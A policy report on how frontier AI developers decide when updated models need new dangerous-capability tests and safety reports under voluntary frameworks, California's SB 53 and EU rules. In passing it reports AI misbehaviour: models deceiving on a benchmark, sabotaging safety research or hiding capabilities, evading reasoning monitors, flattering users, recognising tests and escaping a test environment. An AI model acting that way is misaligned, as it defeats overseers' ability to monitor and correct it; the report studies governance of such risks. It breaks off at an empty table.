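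### The multiples in the first versions

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even partway through a training run, according to the policy text quoted in the critical post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

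OpenAI chose a lower multiple that December. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company promised to run evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including any ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". Smaller increases in compute could also require tests, but OpenAI had to judge when they did. It set no interval in months for the tests, although its preparedness team had to report to OpenAI's leaders and board every month.

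In May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming" to evaluate its models every time effective compute increased sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* objects that this wording does not commit the company to doing so.

These multiples work together with a safety buffer. If a model passes a test with a sixfold buffer, a model with six times its effective compute should still be below the dangerous level. A company that tests again at four times the effective compute then has room for another 1.5-fold gain while it finishes the tests. Anthropic's first policy combined these two numbers. Google's buffer was at least sixfold, by the critic's account. If it was exactly sixfold, it equaled Google's testing interval and could run out just as the next tests fell due.

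### What effective compute measures

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. It is the number of operations the old methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. A company can estimate it by training small models with the old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same score.

Suppose a company trained its last model with 2 × 10^25 operations and trains the next with 6 × 10^25, three times as many. Its researchers have also found methods that do with one operation what used to take three. The old methods would have needed 18 × 10^25 operations to match the new model, so effective compute has grown ninefold:

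3 (more operations) × 3 (better methods) = 9

That is enough to require new tests under all three of the original rules. If the rules counted only raw operations, the gain would be threefold, which would exceed OpenAI's multiple but not the other two.

Better algorithms alone can also trigger the rules. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. At that rate, a *k*-fold gain takes 12 × ln *k* / ln 6 months. The last column of the table assumes that the company also triples its training compute each year.

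| Multiple | First used by | Better algorithms alone | With three times the compute each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | OpenAI | 4.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 4x | Anthropic | 9.3 months | 5.8 months |
| 6x | Google DeepMind | 12 months | 7.4 months |

A company would therefore pass OpenAI's multiple more than twice a year even without adding chips. For Anthropic and Google, the three-month rule would usually have triggered new tests first, so the time limit probably mattered more than the multiple. OpenAI had no such time limit.

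These dates are averages. Algorithms improve unevenly, and an industry-wide estimate may not fit a particular company. The measure is also less exact than it looks, because a method that saves two-thirds of the compute in a small model may save less in a large one, or may improve a model's performance in mathematics but not in biology.

### Gains that the measure misses

Post-training can make a model much more capable while hardly changing its effective compute. For example, a company may spend a small fraction of the original compute on reinforcement learning and get a model that is far better at programming. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says advances in reasoning let the company improve models "more frequently and sometimes without major new training runs". If one counted such an advance as a better algorithm, its effective compute multiplier would differ widely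 between tasks that reward long reasoning and tasks that don't.

Tools can make a model more capable without further training. A model that can only write text may describe a cyberattack, but with a command line it can try the attack, read the error message and try again. The software that gives a model tools and organises its work into steps, often called a scaffold, can keep improving long after training ends.

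Letting a model work for longer has a similar effect. Suppose it solves a hard problem on 20% of attempts, and the user can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The user pays for more computation when using the model, but its training compute stays the same.

Testers can underestimate a model for the same reasons. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and using the best, or letting it reason in writing before it answered, though the company believed there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that the tests had fallen well short of drawing out the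 models' full abilities, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better tests were unlikely to have changed the conclusion. This argument becomes weaker as models approach the thresholds.

### Anthropic: from four times to "significantly more capable"

Anthropic loosened its testing rule when it rewrote its policy in October 2024. It kept the fourfold multiple but stopped counting post-training toward it. Six months of accumulated post-training improvements would separately require a full assessment, whereas the first policy had set a three-month interval.

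Anthropic justified the longer interval by citing its latest tests, which it had finished three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra days had let its staff get better results out of the models, and that a six-month interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do). *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* calls the new rule weaker, partly because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. The commenter from Anthropic replied that they did not understand this objection.

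Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six, so the six-month interval still ended well before algorithms alone would produce a fourfold gain. But it allowed twice as long for unexpected gains from post-training, which was becoming a larger source of progress. Anthropic mentions no further change to the interval in its summaries of its two 2025 updates.

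By February 2026, Anthropic was having trouble interpreting its tests. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. "Clearly" is open to interpretation, but the baseline was a named model that outsiders could use.

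Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, does not require tests when compute rises by a set multiple. Anthropic instead promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results for all its public models and some it uses only internally. The company may analyse similar models together. Between reports, it promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public.

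Anthropic still uses effective compute in a footnote to help define one of the dangers, a dramatic acceleration of AI research. It would consider this to have happened if the pace of progress doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, as in the example above, a year at double the pace would bring two years' progress, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

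### OpenAI: from two times to a "plausible chance"

OpenAI dropped its multiple on 15 April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already covers the risks. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
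- any agentic system, meaning one that acts on its own over many steps, that substantially extends what AI can do
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), if this makes the earlier reports unreliable
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

In a footnote, OpenAI says that distilled, fine-tuned or quantized (stored in less precise numbers to cut running costs) versions of a model that was below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". The exception is when OpenAI has reason to believe that "a significant increase in capability has occurred".

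This default is sensible because most such models are weaker than the original or only slightly better, and testing each as if it were new would waste effort. But the word "unexpectedly" is odd. Taken literally, the example excludes an expected gain, such as when OpenAI trains an update specifically to be much better at finding software flaws and succeeds. The general rule presumably covers this case, since the four items are only examples.

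OpenAI is also unlikely to discover an unexpected gain without testing for it. Its partial solution is Scalable Evaluations, automated tests that it can run often and cheaply. It reserves slower work, such as laboratory studies and consultations with experts, for cases that need it. But the framework requires the automated tests only for covered models, so OpenAI must decide that an update might be much more capable before the framework requires the tests that could show this. General benchmarks could provide a warning, but they can be hard to interpret, as GPT-4.1's mixed scores show. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee appointed by the company's leadership, decides whether a model is covered.

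OpenAI's list of twelve key changes in the new version omits the end of the twofold rule. OpenAI also narrowed a promise about what to test. In 2023 it said it would test versions of a model fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. In 2025 it promised to match its testing methods to the access users would have, and gave fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it releases. This seems to be the change that Steven Adler thought OpenAI should have admitted more clearly.

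In the 2025 version, OpenAI predicted that it would update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the rewrite as already under way. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity while still linking to the April 2025 version. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document on legal compliance that left that framework as the foundation of its approach.

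The August announcement also contains a more concrete trigger. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is "of Sol capability or higher". This rule covers monitoring during development, not dangerous-capability tests, but companies could use a similar comparison with a named model to decide when to run those tests.

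### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

By 2025, Google DeepMind was testing models after exceptional jumps in capability as well as on a schedule, and the company itself judged which jumps were exceptional. It published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. The paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with "limited external accountability".

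METR lists Meta, but not xAI, among the nine companies whose frameworks set out when or how often to test. Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so the result can depend on what other tools are available as well as on how much the model has improved. xAI relies much more on numerical benchmarks, but without a testing schedule it can commit to a precise passing score and still choose when to test.

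### Judgement or numbers

The companies had good reasons to move away from multiples. Effective compute misses many of the gains that matter, and it can also trigger tests when nothing relevant has changed, for instance after a large training run that mainly improved a model's grasp of rare languages. Anthropic also could not show that its multiple worked as intended. In one area of risk, its tests were not designed to establish the promised sixfold buffer, and Anthropic conceded that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on rough predictions and past experience, so the multiple was somewhat less precise than it appeared.

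A fixed deadline can also make tests worse, because staff may skip the slow work of finding out how well a model performs with good tools and instructions. A low score from a hurried test is worse than no score if it convinces people that the model is safe.

On the other hand, a fixed time limit lets people notice when a company breaks its promise. Because its policy set a three-month limit, Anthropic could report that its tests were three days late. A similar admission seems unlikely under the present wording, since a company complies with the policy simply by deciding that a model is not "significantly more capable". The people making that decision may also want to launch the model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group.

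A company relying on judgement can also miss a large gain made in small steps. Suppose it releases five updates, each 15% better than the one before on some measure of hacking ability. None looks significant beside its predecessor, but the fifth is twice as good as the original, since 1.15^5 is about 2. Anthropic's wording deals with this fairly well, because the company compares a new model with those it has already analysed in public, so an update without an analysis doesn't change the baseline. OpenAI's footnote is less clear, because the baseline for a fine-tuned model is the model it came from, which could be the original or the fourth update.

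A testing rule can combine judgement with a fixed minimum. OpenAI's 2023 rule required tests after any non-trivial change, and also whenever effective compute grew by a set multiple, whatever the company thought of the change. Removing that minimum only gave OpenAI the freedom to test less, since it could always test more often. If the multiple was too crude, a maximum number of months between full tests would have been better than no minimum. A time limit would cover gains from tools and post-training as well as from compute, and employees could check it against a calendar. Outsiders could check it too if the company published the test dates, but they can't check growth in effective compute, which only the company can calculate.

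The dates for fixed-interval testing would have to be close together, because a six-month limit would do little about a model that a company trains, releases and replaces within six weeks. For such models, it makes more sense to run automated tests on every release and keep the fixed interval for slower tests.

### When new tests lead to a publication

The table compares what each framework requires a company to test with what it requires the company to publish.

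| Framework | What requires new tests | What the company promises to publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2x effective compute, a major breakthrough, or any non-trivial change | Nothing specific to each round of tests; the board and staff can see the reports |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress, as aims | Nothing tied to the testing interval |
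| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x effective compute without post-training, or six months of post-training improvements | Key materials on evaluation and deployment, without sensitive details |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing report covers | Results for "major deployments" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The need to cover each public model in the next Risk Report | A report every three to six months, and an analysis of any significantly more capable public model |

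OpenAI's current framework can require tests without requiring publication. Its testing rules cover an incremental update with a surprising gain, but the update may not count as a "major deployment", the undefined term that determines when OpenAI must publish. In its announcement the same day, OpenAI instead promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". Neither phrase clearly includes an update that OpenAI tests, finds to be below the High threshold and releases under an old name. When the duty to publish does apply, it is fairly demanding, covering the scope of testing, the evaluations for each category of risk and OpenAI's reasons for deploying the model.

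Google's late publication of the cyberattack alarm for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the same gap between testing and publishing.

Anthropic has come closest to joining the two duties. It reverses the usual order by starting with a publication date, by which it must have test results for every public model. But a Risk Report can describe the situation 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later. A model released just after the first report's cut-off could therefore wait about seven months to be covered, unless Anthropic judges it significantly more capable and publishes a separate analysis. Anthropic expects system cards to fill this gap, since it contrasts them with Risk Reports, which it does not publish with each new model, though its promise to publish a card or addendum applies to each new model family and may not cover every update.

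A company can also publish before any rule requires it to. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, 27 days before Astra's release. The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to publish results only for deployments, and Astra was still in development.

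## Substantially modified models in law

A company that falls short of its own promise to publish safety documentation usually risks only criticism, but since 1 January 2026 California law has required some of this publishing. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model and for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The legislature did not define "substantially modified" and left each large developer to describe how it would apply the term.

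### When an update needs a report in California

Section 22757.12(c) requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model above the 10^26 compute threshold. The developer must decide whether a model fits either category. A developer that released an update and published its report three weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would break the rule.

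The developer must produce the same report for a new model and a substantially modified one, so the distinction between them has no legal effect. For instance, there is no need to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was a new model or a substantially modified version of GPT-5.2-Codex. A developer is exempt only if the update is neither a new model nor a substantial modification.

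The statute, which AGORA reproduces, defines twelve terms but not "substantially modified". California's annual review of the law's definitions does not cover that term either. Instead, section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large frontier developer to explain in its published framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer must also comply with its framework, so it is bound by the test it writes.

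It is unclear whether a developer's framework sets the legal standard or only describes how the developer applies one. Every frontier developer must publish reports, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million need a framework. For smaller developers, "substantially modified" must therefore have a meaning that doesn't depend on a framework, and it would be odd if the same words in the same sentence meant something else for OpenAI. But the legislature asked how each large developer "determines" whether a model is substantially modified, which suggests that it expected the answers to differ. A court could accept any reasonable test and reject one that almost no update would meet. Until a court rules, which updates require a report will mostly depend on the developer's own test.

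The required contents of the report offer some guidance on what "substantially modified" should cover. An update that adds image output makes the basic facts in the old report wrong, even if it adds no danger. An update that doubles a model's skill at hacking makes a large developer's summary of catastrophic risk out of date, though the basic facts remain correct. Since the act is mainly about catastrophic risk, there is a stronger case for treating the second update as substantial.

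The statute is less clear about changes outside the model. It refers to a modified version of the model, so a developer that adds tools or removes a filter on dangerous answers without changing the weights could fairly argue that it has not modified the model.

The statute also sets no minimum standard for the test. A developer could write that an internal committee will consider each update on its merits. This arguably satisfies section 22757.12(a)(6) because it describes how the company decides, but no outsider could show that the committee had broken the rule. The developer can also change its test, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen the test, release an update without a report, and publish the change and its justification afterwards.

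### The developers' compliance frameworks

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published its framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to do so. By summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its reviewers thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" and noted, among other weaknesses, that some did not make clear who makes the decisions. This matters for updates because someone has to judge whether a change is substantial.

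OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, serves as both the framework that SB 53 requires and a public summary of the one that OpenAI keeps for European purposes. In it, OpenAI promises to update a model's report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Examples include further post-training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use or integration that materially increases the risk, and a serious incident.

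OpenAI makes this promise only for models "that are subject to the EU AI Act". The document gives no test for California and does not use the phrase "substantially modified". Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a developer to explain how it revises its framework and how it recognises a substantially modified model. OpenAI explains the first at some length, with an assessment at least every 12 months and a public changelog, but does not directly explain the second.

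The European rule is a poor substitute for California's, although OpenAI could fairly argue that it covers every model that matters because the company sells the same models in both places. OpenAI promises to update the report "as appropriate" after a risk assessment but doesn't commit to finishing before it releases the change, whereas California requires the report by the time of deployment. The tests also differ. If an update made a model much better at hacking, but OpenAI concluded that its safeguards still kept the risk acceptable, its basis for accepting the risk would arguably still hold. OpenAI might then not update the report, though most people would call the model substantially modified.

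The document also provides for "light touch evaluations", which are quicker than a full assessment. OpenAI might run them, for example when it releases an updated model, to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. This could be a good way to apply California's phrase, because a quick test on every update would show which ones need a closer look. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run such tests, so it could release an update without any and still comply with its framework.

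Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. In the announcement, Anthropic mentions substantial modification only in describing the federal law it would like, under which developers would publish system cards at deployment and update them "if models are substantially modified". It does not explain how it would identify such a model, so its preferred law would apparently leave the same question open.

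Google has a more specific rule for running new tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog, quotes this rule in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and thinks Google has already failed to apply it properly. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons at length before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

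When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. This is plausible but not certain, because extra computation alone can greatly raise a score on hard puzzles. Under the wording of Google's own rule, though, a score that more than doubles is a material increase in performance, whichever model produced it.

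xAI had a numerical rule and still found room to interpret it. Its August 2025 framework, as Gallagher describes it, barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. That was before SB 53 took effect. xAI (2025) then declared in a new version, dated 30 December, that its framework complied with the California act, and xAI (2026) has since rewritten it using terms from the EU Code of Practice. The current version sorts a model's behaviour into its potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and skills that can serve both good and bad ends. A test for substantial modification could use the same groups, by asking whether an update makes any of them markedly worse.

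Meta's "uniquely enable" standard would be a much more demanding test if Meta used it for this purpose, because an update could double a model's skill without meeting it.

### How the European rules treat updates

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run. Whatever the developer later builds from that run belongs to the same model's life "rather than giving rise to new models". A developer therefore can't create or avoid a duty by renaming a model, and a product advertised as a new model may legally be an old one. The duty to assess the risks continues throughout the model's life.

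The voluntary EU Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into a template for an imaginary company, but warns that the template may not comply fully. The company carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It repeats the assessment whenever there is a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave, for example whether it deceives people) or its affordances (what its surroundings let it do, for example through tools), or a change in the assumptions behind the original decision. It then updates its report on the model.

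METR's imaginary company also runs lighter tests at set points, such as after each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and just before giving the model new tools. It says it "will" run these tests, while OpenAI says only that it "may". OpenAI dropped the twofold multiple in 2025, but METR's template for European compliance includes it, though METR does not present the template as its own recommendation.

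For its most capable models, the company repeats the full assessment at least every six months. METR lists three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report
- the company will put a more capable model on the market within a month
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" for each risk the company has identified

OpenAI adopts the same three exceptions but words two of them more loosely. The first applies when the model's capabilities have not materially changed, and it doesn't mention propensities or affordances. OpenAI could therefore skip the six-month update for a model that had become more deceptive or gained access to powerful tools, as long as its capabilities were about the same. OpenAI's broader promise about undermined risk decisions might still cover such a change, but only if OpenAI noticed it. The second exception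 applies when OpenAI "plans" to release a more capable model within a month, so the old report stays out of date for longer if that release is delayed.

The last exception depends on comparing the model with what the Code calls a safe reference model, usually one that has already passed a full assessment. For a given risk, a model is similarly safe or safer if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the model scores no higher than the reference model on quick but up-to-date benchmarks, and no known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards would materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not add to the risk.

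Two earlier cases show how these conditions would apply. GPT-6 Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level biology test, the kind of evidence the benchmark condition requires. The developer has to make the comparison separately for each risk, so these results don't cover cyberattacks or loss of control. GPT-4.1 would have had difficulty meeting the condition on differences because it was much easier to jailbreak than o3.

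A developer benefits quite a lot when a model counts as "similarly safe or safer." Under METR's template, the company can skip the six-month assessment and does not have to give independent evaluators access to the model.

The table compares how the two systems would probably treat five changes to a model that is already on sale and above both compute thresholds.

| Change | New report in California? | Updated report in the EU? |
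|---|---|---|
| Further training makes the model much better at hacking | Yes, on any sensible test | Yes |
| The developer adds tools that let the same model act on its own | Unclear, because the model itself is the same | Yes, if the change is material |
| Further training makes the model more deceptive but no more skilled | Depends on the developer's test | Yes, if the change is material |
| Researchers find a danger that the original tests missed | No, because the model is the same | Yes, if it undermines the original decision |
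| The developer renames an unchanged model | No | No |

The European rules cover more kinds of change than California's, but they mainly inform the regulator. Developers send their reports to the EU's AI Office, and according to METR, the public gets summaries "as necessary". In California, developers publish their reports on their own websites. An update could therefore lead to a detailed report in Europe that almost nobody outside the AI Office sees, and to no report in California.

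### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California, New York requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it requires reports for new and substantially modified frontier models. Developers will probably use one test for substantial modification in both states. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, so developers will have an agency to ask when they are unsure whether an update counts.

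Illinois has since passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the two earlier laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three are alike partly because of which bills could pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. Companies were already deciding for themselves which updates needed a document, and the new laws mostly let them continue.

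### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The first two public accusations under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, and both concerned whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Nobody disputed that the models needed documents, and OpenAI published a system card for each.

The first complaint followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. In its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework a High rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

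*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

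Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its case depends on its conclusion that the model did not have enough long-range autonomy to matter, which it could not establish with much confidence. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI handled a similar uncertainty about cybersecurity in the opposite way, assuming that the model had reached High although it could not establish this. That assumption brought in safeguards that OpenAI had already built, while a cautious assumption about autonomy would have required safeguards that it apparently had not built.

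The second complaint came in September and relied on the new Frontier Governance Framework. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. In the framework, OpenAI described risk tiers for its models, numbered one to three, but the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers.

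OpenAI said that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how the company's practices matched particular legal requirements. The cards do contain ratings under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

The complaint is weaker for some risks than others. Forlini says OpenAI committed to a tier in each of four categories, but OpenAI sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its work on that risk exploratory. OpenAI also promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the Preparedness Framework ratings provide much of the same information with different labels.

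Omitting loss of control is the hardest omission to excuse because, as the Midas Project notes, the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. The second tier for this risk describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but that doesn't mean it can reliably evade monitoring, so a reader can't tell which tier it belongs in.

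The statute requires a large developer to report the results of the assessments it carries out under its framework. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, it should have reported the result. If it did not, it needs to explain why assigning one was not appropriate or practicable for a model it had rated Critical in another area. OpenAI could answer that the card's long section on alignment was its assessment of this risk, and a court might accept that.

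### What happens when companies write the rules

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged February violation embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Under the law, a company may adopt almost any plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The two disputes suggest that a company that writes a rule can also interpret it at the moment of release, when it has the strongest reason to prefer the convenient reading. Critics of the law might draw the stronger conclusion that even these requirements are too demanding.

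Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described a similar effect there. He said the policy's strict rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. A strict test for substantial modification would presumably create pressure to call updates minor.

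Legal force also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a compliance document for regulators and a separate safety policy that goes further. Gallagher considers Anthropic's compliance framework much thinner than its voluntary policy, because the framework defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. If OpenAI's two documents had already been separate in February, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex might have had no clear legal basis, because the disputed safeguards came from the Preparedness Framework. The separation has some merit, since a company that faced a penalty for missing any of its goals would set easier ones, but it again leaves criticism as the main way to enforce the more ambitious promises.

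Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the law's lack of detailed instructions is a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards. That seems right for dangerous-capability tests. The argument is less persuasive for updates, because the legislature could have required each framework to include a test that outsiders can check, while letting the company decide what the test contains.

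The Midas Project could bring its complaints only because it could compare OpenAI's published system cards with the company's frameworks. When a developer decides that an updated model is not substantially modified, it need not publish anything, including the decision itself. An outsider would have to notice the change while using the model, then show that it was large enough to count as substantial. A wrong decision not to publish is therefore much less likely to be discovered than a fault in a published card.

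### Enforcement so far

No penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 is publicly known. After the February complaint, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office may be investigating confidentially, so its silence does not show that it found nothing wrong.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. So far the public part of the process has worked this way, with a small nonprofit reading system cards and a magazine reporting what it found. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) takes a more hopeful view, in which the state trusts companies to design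 their own practices and government bodies check their claims. But it also says that California will need to strengthen its means of evaluating models.

If the Attorney General did act, OpenAI's argument about ambiguous wording would help it only partly. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such excuse for failing to comply with the framework, though a court might still read an unclear promise in the company's favour. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so OpenAI, which Gallagher values at $730 billion, would face at most $3 million for the three releases in the September complaint if each counted as one violation.

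*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI urged California to tighten SB 53 in August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken out of a test environment. The company can tighten one part of the system without waiting for the legislature, by adding to its framework a test for when an updated model needs a Californian report.

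## Incremental updates: how new versions of deployed models are documented

Developers largely decide whether an update needs a safety document, and OpenAI has faced this decision often. Between August 2025 and November 2026, it went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 through nine new version numbers and changed several models without renumbering them. Its choices, and a few by Google and Anthropic, show how much the public learns when a somewhat better model replaces one already in use.

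### Four ways to handle an update

A developer can write a full card for the new version or an addendum that relies on an older card. It can also revise the older card, which is a silent revision if nothing marks the change. Or it can describe the update in its release notes and publish nothing about safety.

Unannounced revisions seem to be uncommon. The clearest example is OpenAI's deletion of the "not a frontier model" line from the GPT-4.5 card, which changed a description of the model but did not document a new version. When Google revised its Gemini 2.5 Pro card in May 2025, it dated the revision and gave the March and May versions separate columns. OpenAI now keeps a dated change log at the top of the Astra card, and it labels a passage on automated attacks in the GPT-5.6 card as added on 3 August 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks edits to the GPT-5 card's page, recorded a change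 in September 2026 that affected only links.

Readers can miss a revision even when it is marked. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI added a warning to the Astra card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card's opening summary now also mentions the limits that arise because the model may recognise a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate, shorter page with the same seven headline points, lacks that sentence. Anyone who reads only the overview will see that Astra drew half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but not the qualification.

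OpenAI published only a release note for several updates to ChatGPT's everyday models. In 2026 it changed GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February, GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March and GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, 23 days after publishing the GPT-5.5 Instant card. (Instant models usually answer without reasoning at length first.) OpenAI describes more measured or readable answers and fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in its notes, and mentions no safety document. It may well have tested all three versions privately.

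An update meant to change only style can still affect safety. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini that was intended to improve the length of the model's answers. It did so less than a week after deploying the snapshot, because automated monitoring had found more flagged content. In late April OpenAI had also withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering.

Sometimes the model stays the same and only a setting changes. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at two settings, and mistakenly did the same at a third, called Extended. It restored the Extended setting on 4 February. For 25 days, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before, although the model's name and system card had not changed.

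### The record from 2025 to 2026

The table compares eight updates. "Conduct" includes refusals and jailbreaks, and "dangerous capabilities" includes skills needed for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

| Version | Document | Conduct | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
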